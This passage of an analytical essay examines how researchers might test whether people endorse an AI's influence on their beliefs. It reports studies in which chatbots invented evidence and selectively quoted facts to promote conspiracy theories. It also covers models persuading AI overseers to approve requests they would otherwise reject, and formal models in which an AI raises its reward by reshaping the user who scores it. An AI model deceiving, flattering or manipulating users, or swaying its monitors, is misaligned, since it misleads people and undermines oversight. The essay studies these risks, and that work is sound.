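Raters can make up for some of their ignorance about the user if they share her values. For the rent-cap case, researchers could recruit people whose support starts near 70 for similar reasons, and give them the reasons the user wrote down before the conversation. Raters should match her earlier views because people who already put their support at 30 may approve of anything that moves others toward their own view. They should also match her on more than opinions about the issue. In DeepMind's study, 22 of 24 comparisons between India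 and the UK or US showed significant differences in how often people changed their views or acted on them, so raters in one country may misjudge people in another.

Averaging more raters' judgments reduces the effect of random disagreement. By a standard formula, if one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.2, ten raters reach about 0.71, and it takes 36 to reach 0.9. But averaging does not remove errors that raters share. If all 36 think that other people are gullible, their average will be highly reliable but still biased by that belief.

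The most important check is whether raters can predict what debriefed people decide. Suppose 70% of users accept the influence after debriefing. A rater who always predicts acceptance is right 70% of the time but has a kappa of 0. If another rater predicts acceptance for 80% of users and is right about 76% of the time, chance agreement is 62% and kappa is about 0.37. The second rater has learned something from the transcripts, which the small difference in accuracy understates. Debriefed users' answers are an imperfect proxy for endorsement, so even a perfect score would show only that raters can predict those answers.

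### AI models as assessors

AI models can read thousands of transcripts cheaply, and the studies above already depend on them. They do well on easy cases. DeepMind's judge was 94.8% accurate on examples that experts had marked as clear, but it matched ordinary raters' labels only 57.3% of the time on a second set. The researchers had chosen that set to include difficult cases, building it from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

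When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases, they agreed slightly more with the AI judge (alpha 0.15) than with ordinary people (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulation. But an alpha of 0.15 is very low, and mostly indicates that there was little agreement between experts, ordinary people and the judge about these replies.

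A comparison can help an AI judge detect manipulation. Eshuijs and colleagues showed judges each response next to a more honest version of it, produced with the steering vector. GPT-4.1's average chance of scoring a misleading answer as more manipulative than an ordinary one rose from about 89% to 95%. The comparison made the smallest judge worse, and it made strong judges worse at detecting flattery, which they already detected well. These were 2024 and 2025 models, so the capability levels at which a comparison helps or hurts will have changed. Human raters might also benefit from a comparison, since an omission is easier to notice when the missing fact appears in the response beside it.

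AI assessors can themselves be influenced. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that every model they tested could get AI overseers to approve requests they would otherwise have rejected. A model can't argue back and forth with an assessor that reads only a finished transcript, but the arguments in the transcript may still influence it. Before relying on a model to predict whether the rent-cap user would accept what happened, researchers should test it as they would a person, by giving it her original reasons and the flipped transcript and comparing its predictions with debriefed users' answers.

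## Whether the resulting belief is true

The accuracy test treats an influence as acceptable to the extent that it leaves the person with true or better calibrated beliefs. Unlike ratings, consent and outside assessments, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the influence, and nobody has to remember what the person used to think or guess what changed her mind.

### From wanting the truth to endorsing the influence

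The accuracy test is a proxy for endorsement only if people would endorse whatever improves their beliefs. The argument that they would is short:

1. People want their beliefs to be true.
2. Someone who wants true beliefs would endorse an influence that brings her beliefs closer to the truth.
3. So people would endorse influences that bring their beliefs closer to the truth.

The first premise holds for most questions people ask an assistant. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the correct answer, even if it is inconvenient. But Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* discusses some exceptions, such as patients who choose not to know about their medical condition and people who don't want to hear how a film ends. Jackson also notes that some philosophers value justified belief and knowledge as well as true belief. A student who copies the right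 answer has a true belief but may have wanted to understand the problem.

The second premise is weaker. Someone who wants the truth may still refuse to be tricked into believing it. When people decide whether to endorse an influence, they can consider its method and aim as well as the resulting belief, but the accuracy test covers only the belief. A safer claim is that people would endorse an influence that makes their beliefs more accurate if they had no other objection to it. The test also works only if people would reject influences that leave them with false beliefs, which the argument doesn't show.

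### Scoring a belief

The rent-cap user's ratings of 70 and 30 are levels of support for a policy, and no later event can prove either of them right. A researcher who wants to use the accuracy test has to ask about claims that will turn out true or false. Suppose that before the conversation the user gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the cap won't reduce the number of flats built over the next five years, and afterwards she gives it 0.3. The Brier score is the squared distance between her probability and the outcome:

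Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. Her change of mind improves her score from 0.49 to 0.09 if construction falls, which makes the claim false, and worsens it from 0.09 to 0.49 if construction holds up.

Squaring the distance gives people a reason to state what they really think. If the user believes the probability is q but states p, she should expect a score of

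q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her answer affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Without the squaring, someone who thought a claim was 70% likely to be true would expect the best score from saying she was certain of it.

A single claim is a poor test, because something with a 30% chance of happening sometimes happens. With many claims, researchers can average the scores and also check calibration. A person is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which she gives a 70% probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Here are three ways she might answer questions about the same 100 claims, 70 of which are true:

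| Her answers | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every claim | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for every claim | No | 0.27 |
| 0.9 for 60 claims (54 true) and 0.4 for the other 40 (16 true) | Yes | 0.15 |

An assistant that moves her from the first row to the second has made her overconfident. Counting right and wrong answers would not reveal this, because she leans towards "true" on all 100 claims in both rows. If it moves her to the third row, she has become better at telling true claims from false ones.

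When experts disagree and the outcome isn't known, researchers can use the experts' probability as q. The user's move from 0.7 to 0.3 improves her expected score whenever q is below 0.5. Suppose half of housing economists give the claim a probability of 0.2 and half give it 0.6. Her expected score improves by 0.24 if the first group is right and worsens by 0.08 if the second is. The average is an improvement of 0.08, but it would be more honest to report both results and admit that the test hasn't shown whether her belief became more accurate. Researchers could still ask her what share of economists expect the cap to reduce construction. That question can be answered now, and her answer would be far off if the assistant had presented one camp's view as the consensus.

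### An AI that argues for conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues showed that an AI could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Some of the same researchers later ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to test whether the AI succeeded because it was arguing for the truth.

Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue either for the theory ("bunking") or against it, and participants rated their belief again. The consent form had warned everyone that the information in the study might not be accurate.

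The first experiment (1,092 people) used a version of GPT-4o with extra training to stop it refusing requests, and the second (814 people) used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, and it changed beliefs by about the same amount on average whether it argued for a theory or against it. A 20-point push from a starting belief of 50 is equally persuasive in either direction, but if the theory is false, the person's Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.49 when she is pushed towards it and improves to 0.09 when she is pushed away. Arguing against a theory produced very large changes more often, which was the only advantage for the truth.

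The fourth experiment (1,272 people) compared four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

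The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it. Belief fell by 14.0 points in that condition, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Among the other three, the model that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a chatbot evidently doesn't need to constantly make false claims to persuade people of a conspiracy theory.

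The third experiment (818 people) tested this more directly by telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the conspiracy theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as it had been without the truthfulness instruction. The instruction made no detectable difference to how well it argued against conspiracy theories.

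The researchers are inconsistent about how participants rated the chatbot. In their summary, they report that people whose chatbot promoted the conspiracy theory found it more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more, than people whose chatbot argued against the theory. But in one passage of their results, they report that the chatbot that argued against the theory was rated higher, by 0.23 standard deviations. If the difference is that size, then whichever chatbot was rated higher, a randomly chosen person from the group with higher ratings would give a better rating than someone from the other group only about 56% of the time. A good rating is therefore almost no evidence of whether the chatbot was misleading the person who gave it.

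What people would say in public tracked the truth better than what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers suggest people are more careful about claims they might have to defend in front of others.

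### Beliefs after the corrective debriefing

Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory then had a two-stage debriefing. First, they read that the AI may have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and the original instructions and rebutted each false claim. They then rated their belief a third time.

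On average, they believed the theory less than they had before the study, so the retained share defined earlier was below 0. In the fourth experiment, people who had been talked out of a theory got the same debriefing, and their change persisted. A good proxy for endorsement should show this pattern, with people giving up misleading influences and keeping accurate ones.

But participants gave the third rating after a second conversation, in which an AI again tried to change their minds and told them which claims to give up, so the rating doesn't only reflect their considered view of the first conversation. The researchers collected no rating between the written disclosure and this correction, so we can't tell what effect the disclosure alone would have had. They could find out by asking a random half of participants to rate their belief between the two.

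Scoring these changes as gains or losses in accuracy also assumes that the theories are false. One topic that some participants chose was the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute. For them, it is unclear whether a lower rating was more accurate.

### Persuasive conversations and inaccurate claims

People can be misled with true statements, and the largest study of whether persuasion and accuracy go together found that they often don't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and measured how far their agreement with a policy statement moved. A policy preference can't be scored for accuracy, so the researchers checked the models' claims instead, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with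 those of professional fact-checkers.

About 81% of the 466,769 claims were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In one experiment, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 70% under others. When open models sent whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and accuracy fell by 2.2. But training models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing how persuasive they were.

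The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims was a much better predictor of persuasion, and after accounting for it, the researchers found no evidence that false claims gave any additional advantage. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the importance of volume. It found that AI beat even coached champion debaters by about 4 points, but that the lead disappeared when the AI was limited to human message length and speed. A user who receives nearly 300 words at once has little chance to check them.

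Hackenburg and Tappin's team also estimated what would happen if someone combined every feature that made a model more persuasive. Such conversations would contain 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The user would therefore hear between six and seven false claims instead of about one, and between fifteen and sixteen true ones instead of about five. Because users would hear more of both, researchers would have to quiz them afterwards on their beliefs to find out whether they ended up better informed. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories suggests that developers can now do more to keep a persuasive model accurate.

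### Four cases that separate truth from endorsement

A user can end up with a true belief because of a fabricated source. Suppose the housing assistant invents a city audit showing that construction fell by a third after a rent cap. The user lowers her probability that the cap won't reduce construction from 0.7 to 0.3. Construction does fall, so her score improves to 0.09. Once she learns that there was no audit, she will probably reject what the assistant did, and she will have lost her reason for a belief that happens to be true.

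Researchers can partly fix this by scoring more of her beliefs. If she is 90% sure that the audit exists, that belief scores 0.81. They can also score the assistant over thousands of conversations, because an assistant that invents sources will usually support many false conclusions too. But an assistant might give the right answer and fabricate evidence only to make it more convincing. Its users would end up with true conclusions, but many would still object to being lied to.

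Conversely, honest evidence can worsen the user's score. The assistant might fairly summarize ten good studies from other cities that all point to less construction, but then construction in her city does not fall. Her score worsens from 0.09 to 0.49, although she has no grounds for complaint. A fairer test would compare her belief with what the evidence supported at the time. If the studies justified a probability of 0.25 that construction would not fall, her expected score improved from 0.39 to 0.19. But this test again depends on an assessor, who must judge what the studies justified.

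An assistant can also mislead with facts that are all true. In the first three conspiracy experiments, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. The chatbots had picked out suspicious-looking facts and left out the context, which is known as paltering. Checking each claim in such a conversation will turn up few errors, so scoring the user's conclusion works better.

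Suppose twenty cities have tried a rent cap and construction fell in five of them. The assistant describes those five accurately and never mentions the others. Researchers could ask the user in how many of the twenty cities construction fell. If she guesses fifteen, the omission has misled her, even though she couldn't have seen it in the conversation and might have rated the assistant highly. Here, testing her accuracy has an advantage over asking her what she thinks of the conversation.

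Checking whether the resulting belief is true is almost no help in the job case, because the user's weaker preference for living near her family can't be correct or incorrect. Researchers could score related beliefs, such as how often she expects to visit or how much rent she expects to pay. If those are all accurate, the recruiter's influence passes the test, even though it changed what she cares about most. Researchers might also ask how likely she is to be happy in the distant city, but the recruiter could make an optimistic answer true by further weakening her attachment to her family.

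### Better answers and weaker judgment

The accuracy test can also mislead researchers if they check only the beliefs the conversation was about. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and then judged new items without help.

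Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 points. (The researchers had removed the items the AI got wrong, so real assistants would probably do worse.) But on new items that people judged alone right after the chat, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from participants getting worse at spotting fake items.

Participants' unaided judgment showed no sign of improvement after a month of corrections, but it would be premature to conclude that the chatbot damaged it. No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the study could explain some of the decline. Participants judged only a handful of items in each session, and 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by only 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from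 a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The clearest problem therefore appeared within minutes of using the chatbot, and people seem to have at least partly recovered between sessions.

If the whole 15.3-point decline were due to the AI, a person would be more accurate overall only if she used it for more than about 42% of her judgments. Below that, her loss in accuracy when judging alone would outweigh her gain when using it. A heavy user might be content with the net gain, or she might mind depending on an assistant to tell real news from fake. The accuracy test can measure the gain and the loss, but not which matters more to her.

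A person's own impression of what the AI taught her may not help much either. Rani and colleagues classed 18 participants as having begun sceptical and come to believe that the AI was teaching them to spot misinformation. The unaided accuracy of the group they belonged to hadn't improved. The researchers collected confidence ratings but scored each answer only as right or wrong. Combining the two in a Brier score would have shown whether participants had also become overconfident.

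### Improving people's beliefs without their agreement

Some influences improve people's beliefs without their consent. Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for, roughly, interfering with someone's inquiry in this way for the sake of her own beliefs. Alvin Goldman opened the debate in 1991 with the example of a trial judge who keeps certain evidence, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, from the jury because jurors might give it too much weight. He held that someone who controls evidence may sometimes withhold some of it if doing so makes the other person more likely to believe the truth.

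*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) defends such interference on the grounds that people are prone to bias but overestimate their own reasoning. They can see why others should take advice or use reasoning aids, but think they don't need to themselves. Voluntary help will therefore miss many of the people who need it, so Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that it is sometimes right to interfere without consulting them. As Jackson explains, he also requires that the other relevant reasons, such as moral ones, be aligned with the reasons to do with true belief.

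This defence, like Dworkin's defence of paternalism, doesn't help the housing company. It would better suit a city information service whose assistant leaves out a vivid, true story about a landlord bankrupted by a rent cap. Such cases are very unusual, and the service knows that people who hear the story greatly overestimate how often rent caps bankrupt landlords. Suppose that users who don't hear it end up with more accurate beliefs about rent caps.

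One objection is that the service has no right to decide what they hear. This is close to Enoch's point about sovereignty, that on some matters a person should make the final decision even if she would decide badly. A paternalist could answer that leaving out one story is a small intrusion, justified by a large gain in accuracy on an important question.

That answer doesn't meet a second objection, which is that evidence usually bears on more than one question. The bankrupt landlord might be the user's own, in which case she needed to hear the story. To be confident that an omission does more good than harm, the service would have to know what else she believes and what else she is trying to find out. A judge is in a much better position to exclude evidence, because jurors have a narrow set of questions to answer and lawyers on both sides can argue about what to leave out. An assistant that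 talks to thousands of people about anything they like has neither advantage. It still has to select evidence, because users don't want to read everything written about rent caps, but it can give a representative summary and let them ask for the rest.

If Ahlstrom-Vij is right about overconfidence, the people he wants to help will end up with more accurate beliefs but object to how those beliefs were changed. The gain in accuracy might justify the interference, but it is not evidence that they endorse it.

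People might agree to let an assistant leave out evidence that tends to mislead people like them if they knew how often they were wrong. Endorsement requires full understanding, and people are overconfident partly because they don't know their own record. Researchers could ask people to make fifty predictions, show them their Brier scores, and then ask whether they want an assistant to leave out such evidence. If most say yes, the service can ask users for permission instead of being paternalistic. If most still say no, they would rather risk being misled than let someone else choose their evidence.

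## When the influence has shaped the judgment about it

Unlike the truth of a belief, most other proxies for endorsement depend on how the person feels about acquiring that belief. An AI that changed someone's view of a rent cap may also have changed her view of how it persuaded her. Her approval would then be partly a product of the influence she is approving, which makes the measure circular.

### The argument

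The case against asking an influenced person for her verdict runs as follows:

1. A test of endorsement is informative only if unacceptable influences fail it more often than acceptable ones.
2. An influence can change the standards by which a person judges it.
3. An unacceptable influence that changes those standards far enough in its own favour will pass as often as an acceptable one.
4. So when influences change people's standards this much, passing the test is no evidence that they are acceptable.

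The first premise restates the point that a verdict with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information, and the third is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, and on how far such changes go in practice. Beth is the extreme case, since her brainwashers gave her both new values and wholehearted approval of them.

The problem also affects attempts to find bad influence in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, includes criteria for telling distorted values from values a user has genuinely refined. Signs of distortion include resentment at having deferred to the AI and a later feeling of having been "talked into" a moral position. The user also has to connect the regret to something the AI did, which sensibly excludes people who regret an action for other reasons. But a user who was completely persuaded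 has no regret to express, so a count based on these criteria leaves out the cases where the influence worked best.

### How much of the standard changes

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that people whose moral ratings a chatbot shifted in five minutes still held the new ratings two weeks later. But it describes the shifts as domain-specific, and the participants never had to judge the chatbot's secrecy. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change people's moral standards, but much weaker evidence that it changes the standards they would use to judge its influence.

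People also revise some judgments after the influence is disclosed, as the readers who gave up their sponsored books did. If the influence had completely captured their standards, learning about it would have made no difference. Capture is therefore a matter of degree, and it probably differs between the parts of endorsement.

In the rent-cap case, the user's judgment of her new belief is the most vulnerable, because many of the arguments she would use to assess it came from the assistant. Her judgment of the company's aim is vulnerable too, because she now thinks the cap would hurt the city, and so a company that wants to defeat it seems more reasonable to her. Her opinion of secret instructions has probably changed least, since the assistant never discussed them. The job case is worse, because she would use her attachment to her family to judge whether losing some of that attachment matters.

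Endorsement is weaker evidence that an influence is acceptable when some unacceptable influences capture the standards people use to judge them. A rough calculation can use the better proxy from the earlier example, where an endorsement raised the probability that an influence is acceptable from 50% to 75%. Suppose people endorse unacceptable influences that have captured their standards as often as acceptable ones, 90% of the time. If half of the unacceptable influences do this, an endorsement raises the probability only to 60%, and if all of them do, the probability stays at 50%. Researchers can't tell from the ratings how common capture is, because a captured person and one who judged well both answer "yes".

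### The regress

Asking the user whether she endorses the standards she just used may not solve the problem, because she would need further standards to answer, and the influence may have changed those too. If every endorsement must be supported by another, uninfluenced endorsement before it counts, none will ever count. Frankfurt stopped a similar series of desires about desires by appealing to a decisive commitment, but an influence can also produce a decisive commitment.

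The regress starts from a demand for standards without outside causes, which nobody has. The researcher is asking only whether this conversation produced the user's verdict. If the user learned to dislike secret lobbying from a teacher twenty years ago, the housing company didn't cause that standard.

So the regress can end with evidence about which of her standards the conversation changed, instead of another endorsement. That answer fails when an influence has affected all of someone's standards, as in Beth's case, and it would be hard to apply to a person who had talked to the same assistant every day since childhood.

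### A model in which the judge changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores the result.

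In their version, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person whose evaluations provide the scores can change too, and the AI's actions can change her. Her "cognitive state" includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
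- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that the world and the person move to particular new states, given their present states and the AI's action.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

A person in one cognitive state can score steps that she goes through in another. The rent-cap user at 70 has an opinion about conversations she will have at 30, and the user at 30 has an opinion about the conversation that moved her. Someone who wants a single total for a sequence of H steps has to choose whose scores to add up. Three of the eight options that Carroll and colleagues compare are:

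- the person as she is at each moment: Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})
- the person as she is at the end: Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})
- the person as she was at the start: Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Each of the three sums runs from t = 0 to H − 1, and they differ only in the subscript on θ.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is a man called Bob and an AI that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary self. The two Bobs score the AI's actions very differently:

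| Who scores the step | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and the AI acts ten times. The totals depend on who does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | AI always leaves him alone | AI always shows him theories | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 800 | Show him theories |
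| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Show him theories |
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |

When Bob scores each moment as it comes, the AI loses 100 on the first step, before its influence has changed him, and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Influencing him gives the AI a higher total than leaving him alone in any sequence of three steps or more. When only the final Bob's scores count, influencing him gives a higher total even in a single step, because the changed Bob gives the AI 100 and an unchanged Bob would have given it 10.

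The AI's total of 1,000 comes from Bob the conspiracy theorist, and the total of 100 comes from ordinary Bob. Each would reject the other course if asked. An AI scored by the user's final self can therefore raise its score by choosing which self the user becomes. Researchers who compare the average ratings of two assistants can have the same problem, because each group of users has been influenced differently by the time it answers.

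In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person would prefer the AI to leave her alone both before and after it influences her. At first, she gives 5 to a step in which the AI leaves her alone and 0 to one in which it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 and 20 respectively. If we add up the scores she gives at each step, ten steps without influence earn 50, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 185, because the influence makes her rate both kinds of step higher.

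Each Bob's scores reflect his own preferences, so adding them up makes sense only if a point means the same to both. A defender of moment-by-moment scoring could say that the scores are wrong, and that ordinary Bob should give becoming a conspiracy theorist a much lower score if it is so terrible. With ten steps, a score of −801 on the first would be just enough to make the influence not worthwhile. But the other Bob could then raise his scores from 100 to 200, which would make the influence worthwhile again, and neither Bob has a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

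An influence that many people would welcome can produce the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she feels energetic and approves of the nudges, including the ones she gets when she is tired. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's, although most people will trust the energetic Diana more than the converted Bob. If people in a study refuse an influence beforehand and approve of it afterwards, the researchers would need to look at what the AI did to know whether the case is like Diana's or Bob's.

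### Which judge each proxy relies on

Most of the proxies for endorsement resemble one of these choices, though none matches perfectly.

| Whose evaluation counts | Closest proxy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The final self | Post-debrief rating or delayed re-evaluation | Disclosure and later events change her again before she answers |
| The initial self | Prior consent | She judges a description, not the steps themselves |
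| A privileged standard, fixed in advance | Accuracy test or third-party assessor | The accuracy test covers only beliefs, and an outsider may have values she has never held |

The difference in the first row is the reason to debrief people. In the model, new information changes a person's cognitive state, so a debriefed Bob differs from the ordinary Bob and also somewhat from the Bob the AI influenced. If he still gives the conspiracy theories 100, either the debriefing hasn't freed his judgment from the AI's influence or he has a good reason for his score that the researchers have missed.

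Training a model on people's comparisons of its answers also comes close to using the final self, because people compare the answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models trained this way learn to flatter people or hide information from them.

An informed counterfactual judgment doesn't fit any row, because the final self reports how the initial self would have scored the influence.

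The privileged standard prevents the AI from choosing its judge, but someone still has to choose the standard. One proposal in philosophy is to use the evaluations of an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Since no such observer is available, a researcher has to settle for a check of the facts or a panel of ordinary people, and defend that choice.

The model also gives each step only one score, so an objection to the method can't be distinguished from an objection to the new belief or the aim. A study of endorsement should keep these apart. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that letting people score the change from one way of evaluating to another would better capture whether an influence was legitimate.

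### Trusting the earlier self

The simplest way to avoid circularity is to judge an influence by what the person wanted before it began. This protects Bob if he starts out ordinary. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him, his initial preferences favour showing him more theories for ever. If he then lost interest in them by chance, the best action by this standard would be to revive his interest. This is lock-in, where the AI holds someone to the evaluations he had when it learned them.

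Asking Bob again every month may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answer each time. Lock-in can also happen without any earlier manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages those ways of thinking after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

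Relying on the initial self also doesn't stop the AI from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An AI serving his initial self would motivate him to become one. He would then hate the life, scoring it at −10 per step, but the AI would keep encouraging him because his initial self wanted it to.

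Someone could reply that Derek knowingly chose what he got. A right to withdraw would at least let him stop when he changed his mind, but it wouldn't help Bob, who wouldn't want to withdraw once he was a conspiracy theorist.

### Comparing with the path without AI

People change without AI, so another option is to ask how someone would have changed without its influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for the software that chooses what people see in a feed, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They define "safe shifts" as changes that a designer has some reason to trust, and flag changes that differ greatly from them. A safe shift could be no change at all, or the change that a feed of randomly chosen items would produce, which approximates having no recommender.

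To measure the departure, they take the items a person chose from the feed and compare how much she values them with how much she would have valued them had her preferences followed the safe path:

distance = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t describes the item chosen at step t, u_t describes her preferences at that step, and u_t^safe describes her preferences on the safe path. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. The distance is large when she enjoys items she would not have enjoyed without the recommender.

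They tested the idea on simulated users, whom they had designed so that a recommender could gain by changing them. One recommender learned only to maximize long-run engagement. Another also had to choose items that would suit the user's initial preferences and her preferences on the random-feed path. These are the average totals over ten steps:

| Recommender | Value by the user's current preferences | By her initial preferences | By her preferences on the random-feed path |
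|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender did best by the users' current preferences, but its choices had slightly negative value by the other two standards. The added terms lowered the score for current preferences by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. Successful training should produce that improvement, since the second recommender learned to maximize the sum of all three scores. The result shows that a designer can enforce a standard like this, but not that users would endorse the outcome.

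A real company can't observe its users' preferences and would have to infer them from clicks. In a test of this approach, the estimates still ranked the two kinds of recommender correctly. But for an engagement-only recommender trained on simulated users, the estimated sum was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36, so the estimates made the manipulative recommender look about twice as good as it was.

In the rent-cap case, the assistant moved the user 40 points from the path without AI, but an honest and complete summary of the evidence might have moved her just as far. The path without AI also isn't always a good one, since a lonely person may get lonelier or a drinker may drink more. Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize this standard for giving up on any improvement over what would have happened anyway. The standard wouldn't even protect Derek, because he would have kept longing to be a poet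 if left alone, so his evaluations on that path still favour pushing him to become one.

### What every possible self would accept

An AI could instead act only when all of a person's possible selves agree that the result is at least as good as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this unambiguous desirability. A way of acting π meets the condition if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

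where EU_θ is the total score that a person in cognitive state θ would expect to give. Among the ways of acting that pass, they keep only those that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off.

The rule can permit real influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor while undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But it can't use the rule to choose between the two, and its choice will decide which person Taylor becomes.

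The rule lets Bob's ordinary self veto the conspiracy theories, so the only acceptable course is to do nothing. But it gives the tired Diana the same veto, so her trainer must also do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. For example, a boy who hates his piano lessons can veto a musical life that he would later love.

Some of the vetoes are also strange. The rule covers every cognitive state that the AI could bring about, even if it never does, so a more persuasive AI would need the agreement of more possible selves before it did anything. Those include selves that only manipulation could produce. A version of Bob who treasured his conspiracy theories could block an assistant from correcting them, even if he held them only because an AI had lied to him.

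### Limits on the size and speed of change

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI will change people's preferences and tries to limit how. Two of its conditions bear on circularity. The first requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, be no more than slightly dissatisfied with what happened. Alone, this condition has the same weakness as any judgment made after the influence, because the AI may have shaped the preferences she judges by. The second limits how far the AI may move those preferences from where they would have been under a chosen baseline.

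The baseline can vary with the setting. For most products it might be minimal intervention, while for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the gap between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline at time t, the condition has two parts:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is a budget for the total, and δ_max is supposed to limit the speed. Suppose a researcher measures how much the user in the job case cares about living near her family, on a 100-point scale, once a week for eight weeks. If the assistant opens a gap of 5 points in the first week and adds 5 more each week, the gap reaches 40 points and the weekly gaps total 180. If it instead did nothing for seven weeks and then opened a 40-point gap in one evening, the total would be only 40. Under the budget alone, the sudden change would count as much less serious.

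δ_max doesn't fully solve this, because it limits the whole gap rather than how much the gap has grown. The gradual assistant exceeds a limit of 5 points in the second week, although it never moves her by more than 5 points a week. A limit of 40 allows the sudden change. To limit how fast she changes, the limit would have to apply to the change in the gap from one week to the next.

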